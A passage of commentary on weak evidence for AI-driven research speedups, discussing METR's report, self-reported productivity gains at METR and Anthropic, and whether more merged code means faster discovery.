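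Evidence about the research input is weak. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains from AI of about 2× among its own staff and about 4× at Anthropic, and urges caution about both. Anthropic also says its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. But people can write far more code without making discoveries any faster, especially if they are waiting for experiments.

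METR had access to much better evidence when it examined Anthropic in October. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later removed from the published report had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to combine it. If people inside a leading lab can't yet tell how strong its feedback loop is, its rivals are very unlikely to work it out from a loss curve.
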